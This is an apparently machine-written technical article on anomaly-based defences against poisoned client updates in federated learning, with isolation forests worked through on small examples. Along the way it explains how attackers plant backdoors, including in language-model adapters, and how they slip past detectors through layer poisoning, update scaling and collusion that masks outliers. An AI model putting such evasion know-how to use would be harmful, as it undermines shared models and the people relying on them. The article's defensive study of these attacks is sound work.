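# Unsupervised anomaly detection on model weights as a defence against poisoned updates in federated learning

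## Federated learning and poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. For example, a phone keyboard can learn to predict the next word without anyone uploading what they type. Besides phones, the usual participants include connected vehicles, hospitals, banks and insurance companies, according to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022). A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients, which train it on their own data and send back the results for the server to combine.

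The server never sees the clients' data, which makes federated learning attractive but also vulnerable. The server has no direct way to check that a client trained honestly, so a client can return a poisoned update, a change meant to damage the shared model or to plant a behaviour in it. One defence is anomaly detection, in which the server scores every update in each round by how unusual it looks and leaves out the most unusual ones.

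### One round of federated averaging

Most of this work builds on federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A neural network can be treated here as a long list of numbers, called its weights. Even the small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has 1,663,370 weights.

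A round starts when the server picks a random subset of clients and sends each one the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ training examples into small batches. For each batch it nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch, and it may go through its whole data set several times. It ends up with new weights $w^k_{t+1}$. The update is the difference, $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. The server then computes

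$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that all clients in the round hold together. In words, the new model is the old one plus the mean of the updates, and clients with more data count for more. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

A single extreme value can shift a mean by any amount. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and one of the model's weights is 0.50. Nine honest clients send updates for that weight between 0.01 and 0.03, which add up to 0.18. If the tenth client sends 0.02, the mean update is 0.02 and the weight rises to 0.52. If it sends −1.00 instead, the mean is (0.18 − 1.00)/10 = −0.082 and the weight falls to 0.418, a change about four times as large and in the wrong direction.

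The attacker can also choose the exact mean. For a mean of 0.30, the ten updates must sum to 3.00, and the honest ones sum to 0.18, so the attacker sends 2.82. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that under any weighted sum of the updates, one client that knows the others' contributions can force any result. Rough knowledge is often enough. An attacker who guesses that the honest updates are small and sends 3.00 gets a mean of 0.318.

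An update of 2.82 is easy to spot among values near 0.02, but attackers can also send moderate values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that these are difficult to detect, and that a few machines sending only such values can still do significant damage.

### How clients poison, and what for

A client can poison its data or its weights. The simplest way to poison data is label flipping, in which the client changes the labels on some of its data, for example from airplane to bird, and then runs the training software as instructed. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues tested this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) with 50 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When 40% of the clients relabelled all their dogs as cats, the final model recognised no dogs.

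Poisoning the weights directly, known as model poisoning, gives the attacker far more freedom than poisoning the data. The attacker can multiply its update, flip the signs, add noise, or train with a second objective that rewards looking normal. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) compared the two attacks on a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients. Making the model produce the attacker's word half the time took 8 compromised clients when the attacker could alter the weights and 400 when it could alter only the data. A detector has to handle both attacks, because poisoned data also changes the update that the server receives.

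Attacks also differ in aim. Untargeted attacks try to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In one example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the model labels cars with a racing stripe as birds and handles every other picture normally. Dog-to-cat label flipping falls somewhere between the two, because it destroys accuracy on one class and mostly leaves the others unaffected. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) groups it with backdoors as "targeted" poisoning, whereas *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) reserves "poisoning" for untargeted attacks. Here "poisoned update" covers all of these attacks.

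The attacker's aim matters for detection because it affects how far a poisoned update has to differ from a normal one. As *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) notes, a client that wants to degrade the whole model has to change its update a lot. Inserting a backdoor requires a much smaller change.

### Honest clients that differ

Poisoned updates are harder to detect because honest updates also differ from one another, since clients hold different data. One person photographs dogs and another food, and neither collection resembles the population's. Researchers call such data heterogeneous or non-IID (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", the case in which every client's data are a fair sample of the whole).

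Researchers rarely have access to real clients, so they simulate them by splitting up a public data set, using a single number, alpha, to control how uneven the pieces are. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explored a wide range of alpha values. They drew each simulated client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into parts, with alpha as its concentration parameter. As alpha grows, every client's shares approach the overall mix, and as alpha approaches zero, each client holds a single class.

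If the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are split equally among ten clients, each gets 5,000. At a very high alpha, every client has about 500 images of each class. *Orchestra* (2022) reports that at an alpha of 0.1, ten clients held 6.25 of the ten classes on average, or 4.87 counting only classes that made up at least 1% of a client's images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Q-LocalAdam* (2026), also at 0.1, the largest class made up 65.7% of a client's data on average and over 96% for some clients. A typical client might therefore have about 3,300 images of trucks and far fewer of any other class.

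A second method of splitting the data complicates comparisons between papers. It draws client shares for each class, rather than class shares for each client, so clients differ in how much data they have as well as in their mix of classes. *Federated Learning with Projected Trajectory Regularization* (2023) used this method with an alpha of 0.01, and its ten clients held between 2,936 and 9,419 images. Since federated averaging weights updates by the amount of data, the largest client had more than three times the weight of the smallest.

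Differences between clients' data can lower a model's accuracy even when nobody attacks. In their most skewed settings, Hsu and colleagues got 30.1% accuracy from plain federated averaging and 76.9% after they added momentum on the server, which carries over part of past updates. These differences also make poisoned updates harder to detect, because an honest client whose images are almost all of trucks sends an update unlike anyone else's.

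### Filtering without labels, and the alternative

"Unsupervised" here means that the server has no labelled examples of past attacks and no trusted data of its own, so it judges the updates only by examining them. Some defences do use trusted data. In one that Wang and colleagues describe, the server collects a small clean data set, perhaps 100 examples, trains on it, and trusts each client according to how closely the direction of its update matches that of the server's own. This gives the server a fixed reference, but someone has to supply clean data that resemble the clients' data.

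In practice, unsupervised detectors often still depend on assumptions about how many updates are poisoned. Some learn what normal updates look like from earlier rounds, which works only if those rounds were mostly clean. Many also need a contamination setting, the share of updates to treat as abnormal.

The main alternative to filtering is robust aggregation, which replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. Three such rules appear in nearly every comparison.

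Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each of the $n$ updates by the sum of its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates, where $f$ is the number of poisoning clients the rule has to withstand. The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. Krum's convergence guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$.

For each weight, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the clients sent. In the example above, it gives 0.02 even with −1.00 in the list, provided the honest values are spread evenly around 0.02.

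The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. It drops a fixed share of the values at each end, the largest and the smallest, and averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end of the same list gives a mean of about 0.019.

Unlike these rules, a filter identifies suspect clients. It would remove the tenth client's update entirely and average the other nine. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, see identifying the client as an advantage, because the server can then report the client, withhold the model from it, or refuse to pay it.

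They also object that Krum and the trimmed mean require the fraction of attackers, which nobody knows in advance. The objection is fair, but a detector with a contamination setting needs much the same number. Their own hard threshold, the average anomaly score of the round, avoids this problem. However, unless all scores are equal, at least one client always scores above the average, so the server drops clients in practically every round, even when there is no attack.

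A filter also needs access to each individual update. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, using cryptography to reveal only the sum of the updates to the server.

### How to tell whether a filter works

The detection rate is the share of poisoned updates that a filter flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest updates it flags. Suppose 50 updates arrive, 10 of them poisoned, and the filter flags 9 of the poisoned updates and 3 of the honest ones. Its detection rate is 9/10, or 90%, and its false alarm rate is 3/40, or 7.5%. If all 50 updates were honest, the same false alarm rate would lead the server to discard nearly four of them per round on average.

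The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the final model does what the attacker wants. A good detection rate does not guarantee a low attack success rate. In the example, one poisoned update gets through every round, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one attacker in one round to plant a working backdoor.

Papers also report the model's ordinary accuracy, but this alone is very little evidence of how well a filter works, because a model with a backdoor can still be accurate on clean data. In *FedDLAD*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2025) trained models with 50 clients, a fifth of them planting a backdoor. With no defence and an alpha of 0.5, their model for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, was 99.3% accurate on clean images, but the attack success rate was 100%. With the median as the defence, accuracy was the same and the attack success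 rate was 99.8%.

A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because a defence can stop the backdoor while ruining the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at the same alpha, Krum cut the attack success rate from 85.4% to 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 77.8% to 45.6%.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. When Tolpegin and colleagues' attack stopped a model from recognising dogs, its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs make up just a tenth of the test images. Overall accuracy can hide the harm from false alarms in the same way. If clients hold similar data, the server can discard several honest updates with little effect on the model, because the remaining updates contain much the same information. But when only one client has many truck images, discarding its updates leaves the model unable to recognise trucks, while overall accuracy falls by perhaps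 a few points.

### From the first filters to current ones

Using anomaly detection to find malicious contributors is older than most of the federated learning literature. In 2016, Shen, Tople and Saxena presented *AUROR*, which clusters users' contributions to find the malicious ones, and reported an accuracy loss of only 3% with 30% of users adversarial. Li and colleagues brought detection to federated learning in 2019 with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, using the rebuilding error as the anomaly score. The 2020 follow-up, *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, trained its detector on updates from ordinary centralised training, so it was not strictly unsupervised. In the same year, Tolpegin and colleagues showed that principal component analysis, which reduces many numbers to a few, could separate label-flipping clients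 from honest ones.

Later filters added other kinds of evidence. *FLANDERS* (Gabrielli, Tolomei and colleagues, 2023) treats the models that clients send over successive rounds as a time series, and targets the extreme case in which malicious clients outnumber honest ones. Recent work focuses more on how to handle updates after the initial detection. Ding and colleagues follow a neighbour-based detector with a second check on individual weights, then readmit some of the rejected updates that resemble the trusted ones. *FedSurrogate* (2026) keeps flagged clients in the round but replaces their most suspect layers with those of a similar trusted client.

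The detectors themselves fall into a few families, which differ in what they take honest updates to look like:

- Isolation forest: honest updates sit in the bulk of the data, where it takes many random cuts to separate one from the rest, while poisoned updates are few and come apart quickly.
- Local outlier factor: an honest update has neighbours about as close to it as their own neighbours are to them.
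- Principal component analysis: honest updates vary along a few shared directions, with little left over.
- Kernel methods: honest updates fill a region, possibly a curved one, that a boundary can enclose.
- Autoencoders: honest updates are regular enough for a network to compress them and rebuild them with little error.

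## What the detector is given: from millions of weights to a few numbers

A training round typically yields between 10 and 100 updates, each a list of a million or more numbers. With 50 clients and the digit-recognition network from McMahan and colleagues, the server receives a table with 50 rows and 1,663,370 columns. Most statistical methods are better suited to tables with many rows and few columns, so most defences shrink each row before scoring it. Nearly every way of shrinking a row discards some information, and an attacker can hide malicious changes in the discarded part.

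### Distances between very long vectors

Most detectors depend, directly or indirectly, on the distances between updates. In very long vectors, random differences add up to almost the same total for every pair. Suppose each of an update's $d$ entries is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For two updates $x$ and $y$, each squared difference $(x_j - y_j)^2$ has mean $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8}\,\sigma^2$. The squared distance is the sum of $d$ such terms, so its mean is $2d\sigma^2$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{8d}\,\sigma^2$, and its relative spread is

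$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}\,\sigma^2}{2d\,\sigma^2} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}} .$$

With two entries the spread is 100%, so some pairs are close together and others far apart. With 100 entries it is 14%, and with the digit network's 1,663,370 it is 0.11%. With that many entries, each update is about as far from its nearest neighbour as from its furthest. Other distributions behave similarly. For example, an appendix to *Deep Hashing using Entropy Regularised Product Quantisation Network* (2019) shows distances concentrating for points drawn evenly from a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle.

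Suppose an attacker takes an ordinary update and adds a harmful change a tenth as long, at right angles to everything else. Its squared distance to the other updates rises from $2d\sigma^2$ to $2.01d\sigma^2$, or by 0.5%. If honest updates followed the model above, this would stand out against a spread of 0.11%. But an honest update that is 1% longer than the others, perhaps because the client trained slightly longer, has squared distances 1% above normal, which is twice the attacker's excess. Real updates differ in length by much more than 1%. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) also warns that when defences score complete updates, honest variation across so many dimensions can obscure the malicious part.

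Having so few updates causes another problem. Once the server subtracts the round's mean, the $n$ updates sum to zero, so each one is determined by the others, and together they span at most $n - 1$ directions. Fifty updates span at most 49 directions out of 1.66 million.

The server can describe each of the 50 updates with 49 coordinates without changing any of the distances between them. However, when 50 points span all 49 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the rest. A clean split between two groups of raw updates is therefore no evidence that one of them is poisoned.

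Near-equal distances also mean that no direction stands out. Three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, for example, have no long axis. Abramson and Goldstein prove the general version in *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices*: $p + 1$ points in $p$ dimensions are all equally far apart exactly when their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, meaning they spread equally in every direction. Fifty updates that differed only by random noise would come close to this arrangement. A detector needs more than noise to work with, such as directions shared by honest clients or by colluding clients.

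### Weights, updates and angles

The simplest input is the whole vector, either the client's new weights or its update. For ordinary distances within a round the choice makes no difference, because every client started from the same $w_t$, which cancels out. For angles it matters a great deal. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

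which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the shared model is (100, 0) and two clients send the updates (0, 1) and (0, −1). The cosine similarity of the updates is −1, but that of the new weights, (100, 1) and (100, −1), is 0.9998. The part that all clients share swamps the disagreement.

Many defences keep only a matrix of cosine distances (one minus the cosine similarity) between clients' updates. For 50 clients, this means 1,225 pairs instead of 83 million weights. Cosine distance ignores length, so using the matrix amounts to scaling every update to length 1.

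Scaling updates to unit length can make poisoned ones easier to detect. Suppose two honest clients send (1, 0.1) and (6, 0.6), which point the same way, and a poisoning client sends (0.9, 0.9). Before scaling, the honest updates are 5.02 apart, while the poisoned one is only 0.81 from the first of them, so the longer honest update looks like the outlier. After scaling, the honest updates are identical and the poisoned one is 0.67 away from both.

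After this scaling, the server can no longer detect an attacker who simply multiplies an update. This is harmless if the server also averages the scaled updates. If it scores the scaled updates but averages the originals, a multiplied update passes the filter and keeps its extra influence on the average.

Angles can also fail when the attacker imitates honest directions, as *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) notes from earlier work. *FLAegis* tries to sharpen the contrast by applying a time-series technique before computing the cosine matrix. It cuts the flattened list of weights into equal segments, averages each segment, and replaces each average with a letter according to its size. The averaging can remove poison along with noise, though. If an attacker changes four neighbouring weights in one segment by +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, the segment's average stays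 the same.

Frequency coefficients have a similar weakness. The server treats the flattened weights as a signal, rewrites it as a sum of waves, and keeps the strengths of some of the waves, usually the slow ones. Keeping only the slow waves removes any change that alternates quickly along the list. The weights also have no natural order, unlike the samples in a sound recording, so renumbering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the coefficients but not the network's behaviour. This does little harm within a round, because all clients use the same numbering, but a wave's speed has no fixed relation to what the network does.

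### Random projection

Random projection comes with a mathematical guarantee. The server multiplies every update by the same random matrix $R$, which has $k$ rows and whose entries are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance $1/k$. One form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that if

$$k \ge \frac{6 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3},$$

then with probability at least $1 - 1/n$, all pairs among the $n$ updates satisfy

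$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 \le \lVert Ru-Rv\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 .$$

The formula does not include the number of weights, so for 50 updates and an error of at most 10%, about 5,030 numbers per update are enough whether the model has a million weights or a billion.

That is still far more than the 49 coordinates that preserve the distances exactly. But those coordinates depend on the round's updates, whereas the server can fix a random matrix in advance and use it in every round. A random projection can also help when calculations on the full vectors would take too much computation. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a defence that combines such a projection with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers.

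The projection preserves the faults of the original distances and adds its own error. The harmful change in the earlier example raised squared distances by only 0.5%, which an error of up to 10% can easily hide.

### Poison in one layer

A neural network processes its input in layers, which vary widely in size. The digit network has four layers with weights. The last one turns 512 intermediate values into scores for the ten digits and has only 5,130 of the network's 1,663,370 weights, or 0.3%.

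Suppose an attacker sends ordinary values except in this last layer, where its changes are typically three times as large as an honest client's. Under the same random model, each weight in the last layer adds $(9 + 1)\sigma^2$ to the squared distance from an honest update, instead of $2\sigma^2$. This raises the squared distance over the whole vector from 3,326,740$\sigma^2$ to 3,367,780$\sigma^2$, so the distance grows by 0.6%. The distance measured in the last layer alone more than doubles.

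Çağlayan (2023), in *Cluster-Based Scoring for Malicious Model Detection in Federated Learning*, calls this attack layer poisoning. In his defence, a client's score is the percentage of its weights that fall within a normal range, which is calculated separately for each weight from all clients' values. The server sorts the scores into two clusters and drops the smaller one if the gap between them exceeds a threshold, usually around ten points. An attacker who moved every weight in the digit network's last layer out of range would lower their score by only 0.3 points. He therefore proposes scoring and clustering each layer separately.

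Some defences, including STAR-FL, use only the last layer. This makes sense for label flipping, since the last layer connects the network's internal features to the classes. It also reduces each of the digit network's updates to 5,130 numbers. But an attacker who knows this can keep the last layer normal and train the backdoor into the earlier ones.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early defence that scores all layers. Lin, Wu and colleagues argue that layers do different jobs and have different ranges of values, so joining them into one vector loses important information. For each layer, FLD gives every client an outlier score based on how well its weights connect to those of neighbouring clients. A client's layer counts as abnormal if its score is more than three median absolute deviations from the median score, where the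 median absolute deviation is the median distance of the scores from their median. The server drops a client if at least half of its layers are abnormal.

The comparison with whole-model defences gives this argument some support. Bulyan, which combines Krum-style selection with a trimmed mean, held a backdoor to 0.85% success on MNIST, where the network was small, but the backdoor succeeded 91.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, where the network was much larger. FLD stopped the backdoor completely on both datasets, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 88.97%, against 89.60% with no attack. FLAME, which clusters complete updates, was the best whole-model defence and came closer to FLD, allowing 7.0% backdoor success on CIFAR-10.

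Network size does not fully explain whether a defence works, either. A defence based on a whole-vector median failed on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor success rate was 86.2%, but worked on Tiny ImageNet, where the rate was 0.6%, although both experiments used versions of the same large network.

FLD's voting rule also leaves it open to Çağlayan's attack. An attacker who poisons one layer out of 20 receives at most a few votes against them and stays in the round. Dropping a client for a single abnormal layer would fix this but cause many more false alarms. If each layer independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest client with 20 layers has an 18% chance of at least one.

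### Summary statistics

A server can also summarise each update, or each of its layers, with a few statistics, such as the mean, the standard deviation and the largest value. FIDELIS and SecureFed-AI, two defences built on isolation forests, use short lists of such features. These statistics give the detector a manageable number of inputs, but they don't show which weights changed. For example, shuffling all the weights within a layer would wreck the model but leave these statistics the same.

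*Layer-Wise Weight Statistics for Node Classification and Defense* (Berns, Akai and colleagues, 2025) tested such statistics on DistilBERT, a small language model with six main layers. Ten clients trained it for ten rounds to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers ran this ten times normally and ten times with 10% of one client's reviews mislabelled, or about 1% of all reviews. For each layer they computed eight statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, two quartiles, and the number of outliers. They counted any weight more than one standard deviation from the layer's mean as an outlier. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would include almost a third of the weights.

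Five kinds of classifier distinguished normal from abnormal training with 93% to 98% accuracy using these 48 numbers. The same classifiers were 69% to 82% accurate when given a single raw weight from each layer.

This is weak evidence for unsupervised detection. The classifiers learned from labelled examples of normal and abnormal training, and one arbitrary weight per layer is an easy baseline to beat. All the data came from 20 training runs. Rounds from the same run resemble one another, so a classifier could score well by recognising the run, unless the researchers kept all of a run's rounds in the same set, training or test. They left heterogeneous data to future work, although an honest client's statistics are most likely to look abnormal in that setting.

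### Adapters for language models

Clients that fine-tune a large language model together often train only a small add-on, called an adapter. The most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, usually multiplied by a constant. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of 8, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. In the *Safe-FedLLM* experiments (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), each client trained 3.41 million adapter weights for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the update was only about twice as long as the digit network's.

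The server still has to decide whether to score $B$, $A$ or their product. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the product unchanged, so clients can send different factors that have the same effect on the model.

Tao and colleagues take the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, scale them to length 1, and feed them to a simple classifier trained beforehand on labelled honest and malicious updates. In tests with ten clients, three of which trained on harmful material, the version that scores each client's final update caught every poisoned update, with false alarm rates between 2.5% and 7.5%. However, precision fell as training went on and the updates drifted. The classifier also needs every client to start from the same random adapter used to produce its training data, and it may not work for a different language model. Because of the scaling, an attacker could multiply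 an update without changing its score, and the larger update would have more effect on the shared model because the server averages the original updates.

*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with image classifiers. It found that $B$ fluctuated so much, even for honest clients, that it would cause false alarms, while $A$ was steadier and still distinguished poisoned updates. The results may differ because of the labels. A classifier trained on labels can learn which variation in $B$ is harmless, but Zhang and colleagues had no labels, so they needed a signal that was already stable.

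They reduce each $A$ to two statistics of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. One statistic measures how evenly the values are spread, and the other is the five largest values' share of the total. These statistics let the server compare clients whose networks have different shapes, but they discard the directions, so two adapters that do unrelated things can get the same score. Their example threshold, the 95th percentile, also removes only one client from a round of ten, although two of the ten were poisoning in their tests.

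Scoring the product avoids the ambiguity between factors. In October 2026, Li, Cai and colleagues did this by rebuilding each client's $BA$ and subtracting the current global one. For the matrix above, this takes about 134 million multiplications per client and produces 256 times as many numbers as the factors contain. A detector that needs only distances can avoid most of this work by calculating the inner products of these changes directly from the thin matrices. On a news classification task, a small Qwen model reached 88.95% accuracy with their defence, against 85.68% with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. But their defence also uses a graph autoencoder and a memory of earlier rounds, so the comparison does not show how much the choice of input helped.

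*FedLNS*, from August 2026, is also unsupervised, but it screens clients that train a whole language model instead of an adapter. It scores only the changes to the normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network and have relatively few weights. Li, Park and colleagues simulated 200 clients, 20 per round, with 40% of all clients training on randomly chosen words in place of the correct ones. With heterogeneous data, a GPT-style model reached a perplexity of 1,287, against 1,580 for the best of six other methods. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better, and both figures describe very weak models. The attack was also crude, and the researchers explicitly exclude attackers who make their normalisation layers resemble those of honest clients, which would be a natural tactic against this defence.

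Better evidence that adapter weights can reveal subtle backdoors comes from outside federated learning. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines finished adapters of the kind people share online. It uses statistics of their singular values to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, and does so perfectly for three families of language model. A finished adapter contains the whole backdoor, but a federated update contains only one round of training, and the attacker can spread the backdoor over many rounds.

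### Eight updates to score

A small example makes it easier to compare the detector families. Suppose a server has reduced eight updates to two numbers each:

| Update | Position | Client |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | honest |
| B | (1, 0) | honest |
| C | (0, 1) | honest |
| D | (1, 1) | honest |
| E | (2, 1) | honest |
| G | (6, 0) | honest, with rare data |
| P | (3, 4) | poisoning, colludes with Q |
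| Q | (3, 4.2) | poisoning, colludes with P |

This version is deliberately hard. The honest update G is 4.12 from its nearest neighbour, E, while P and Q are only 0.2 apart. G is also 5.23 from the centre of the main group (A to E), further than P at 4.05 and Q at 4.22.

Removing an honest update by mistake can be worse than not filtering. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the mean of the six honest updates is (1.67, 0.5), and adding P and Q moves it to (2, 1.4). If the server removes only G, which is honest, the mean becomes (1.43, 1.6), which is further from the honest mean than the unfiltered mean is.

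In an easier variant, G is at (2, 0) and everything else stays the same. G is then 1 away from both B and E, and only P and Q lie far from the main group.

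## Isolation forest: abnormal updates are few and easy to separate

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed isolating anomalies directly, whereas most anomaly detectors build a description of normal data and then look for points that do not fit it. *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2012), by the same researchers, defines anomalies as points that are "few and different". If the server repeatedly splits the data at random places, a point far from the rest is soon separated, while a point in a crowd takes many more splits. In a round of federated learning, the method therefore assumes that poisoned updates are rare and lie away from the honest ones.

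### How the forest scores an update

The forest can take either raw weights or summary statistics as its features. The server proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the updates.
2. Pick one feature at random.
3. Pick a cut point at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the subsample.
4. Put updates at or below the cut on one side and the rest on the other. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until every update is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.
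5. Run every update in the round down the finished tree and count the cuts it passes. This count is its path length, $h(x)$.
6. Grow more trees in the same way, typically 100, and average the path lengths to estimate $E[h(x)]$.

If a tree stops at its height limit with several updates still together, the server adds an estimate of the cuts it would have needed to separate them. The anomaly score is

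$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of updates used to grow each tree and $H(i) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1i$. The term $c(n)$ is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a standard structure in computer science that has the same shape. It puts trees of different sizes on a common scale. An update with a path length of exactly $c(n)$ scores 0.5, and shorter paths push the score towards 1. With 50 updates, $c(n)$ is about 7.0, so an update that takes two cuts on average scores 0.82.

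The server still needs a threshold, which it usually sets through the contamination parameter, but it doesn't have to calculate distances, and the units of the features don't matter. If one feature is a mean near 0.001 and another is a length near 50, rescaling either leaves the chance of each split unchanged. This makes the method convenient when the features are different kinds of statistics.

### Scoring the eight updates

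In the easier variant of the eight-client example, where the honest update G sits at (2, 0), the method works. The first feature runs from 0 to 3, and a cut between 2 and 3 separates the poisoned pair, P and Q, from all the honest updates. The second runs from 0 to 4.2, and a cut between 1 and 4 does the same. Each feature has an even chance of selection, so the probability that the first cut splits the pair from everyone else is

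$$\frac12\cdot\frac13 + \frac12\cdot\frac{3}{4.2} \approx 0.52 .$$

One more cut then separates P from Q. Q scores 0.60 and P scores 0.59, averaged over all possible trees grown on all eight updates without a height limit. No honest update scores above 0.54.

In the hard version, G is at (6, 0). Half the cuts on the first feature now fall between 3 and 6 and isolate G, so the first cut isolates G with probability 1/4. The first cut isolates Q only if it falls between 4 and 4.2 on the second feature, which has probability about 0.024. It cannot isolate P, because P shares its first coordinate with Q and lies between Q and the others on the second.

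The full scores are 0.64 for G, 0.56 for Q and 0.55 for P, with the other five below 0.50. A server that drops one update out of eight would therefore drop G, an honest client with rare data. If it dropped two, it would remove G and Q and keep P.

Deleting Q from the round reverses the order of G and P. With seven updates left, P has the highest score, 0.66, and G has 0.62. P is unchanged, and it looked less abnormal before only because Q, the other poisoned update, was close to it.

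### Masking

Statisticians call this effect masking. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019) defines one anomaly as masking another if the second would count as anomalous only when the first is absent. This happens in an isolation forest because a cut that separates a group of similar anomalies from the rest of the data still leaves them together, so isolating each one takes further cuts.

The effect can be calculated exactly when there is only one feature. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, start from the fact that a random cut lands in a given gap with probability equal to the gap's width divided by the whole range. They prove that the expected path length of a value $x$ is a sum over all the gaps between neighbouring values:

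$$E[h(x)] = \sum_{g} \frac{w_g}{d_g(x)} ,$$

where $w_g$ is the width of gap $g$ and $d_g(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the far end of that gap. The gaps to the left of $x$ and those to its right contribute separately.

Suppose five honest clients send the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and up to three colluding clients send values near 10. The formula gives these path lengths:

| Poisoned values | Path lengths of the poisoned updates | Path length of the honest update at 0 |
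|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.48 | 2.68 |
| 10 and 10.1 | 2.48 and 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 10, 10.1 and 10.2 | 2.98, 3.46 and 2.94 | 2.70 |

A single attacker is easy to detect, and two attackers still get the highest anomaly scores in the round. With three attackers, the honest client at 0 has the shortest path and therefore the highest score, even though it is only 1 away from its neighbour and the attackers are 6 away from the nearest honest client.

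Zheng and colleagues also show that for a forest to catch every member of a cluster at the edge of the data, the gap between the cluster and the normal points must grow with the square of the number of anomalies. Going from three colluding clients to nine therefore requires a gap roughly nine times as wide, if the spacing within each group stays equally uneven. A lone anomaly between two equal groups of normal points is also difficult to catch, because the gap required on each side grows with the square root of the number of normal points. This would make a poisoned update between two groups of honest clients harder to detect.

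These results hold for a single feature. In two dimensions, Zheng and colleagues found that the calculation no longer splits into left and right parts, even for four nearly collinear points, and they suspect no general formula exists.

Subsampling is the standard remedy. If the server grows each tree on four of the eight updates, P and Q appear together in only 21% of trees. In a tree grown with P but not Q, P is the only outlier. When the server scores Q on that tree, Q lands in the same leaf as P, so both get short paths.

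Experiments on other data support this, but also show that the sample size matters a lot. *PIDForest* (2019) describes a test with 1,000 points in ten dimensions, including a set of identical anomalies. The isolation forest detected them when its samples were small but had trouble isolating them as the samples grew. *RIFT* (2026), which uses a different kind of tree, also reports that small random subsets break up tight clusters of anomalies that look like a dense normal region in the full data.

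Subsampling helps much less when the attackers make up a large share of the round. If 15 of 50 clients collude and the server grows each tree on ten updates, the average sample contains updates from three colluding clients, and only 12% of samples contain fewer than two such updates. The server can shrink the samples further, but a tree grown on four or five updates represents normal updates poorly, especially when honest clients differ.

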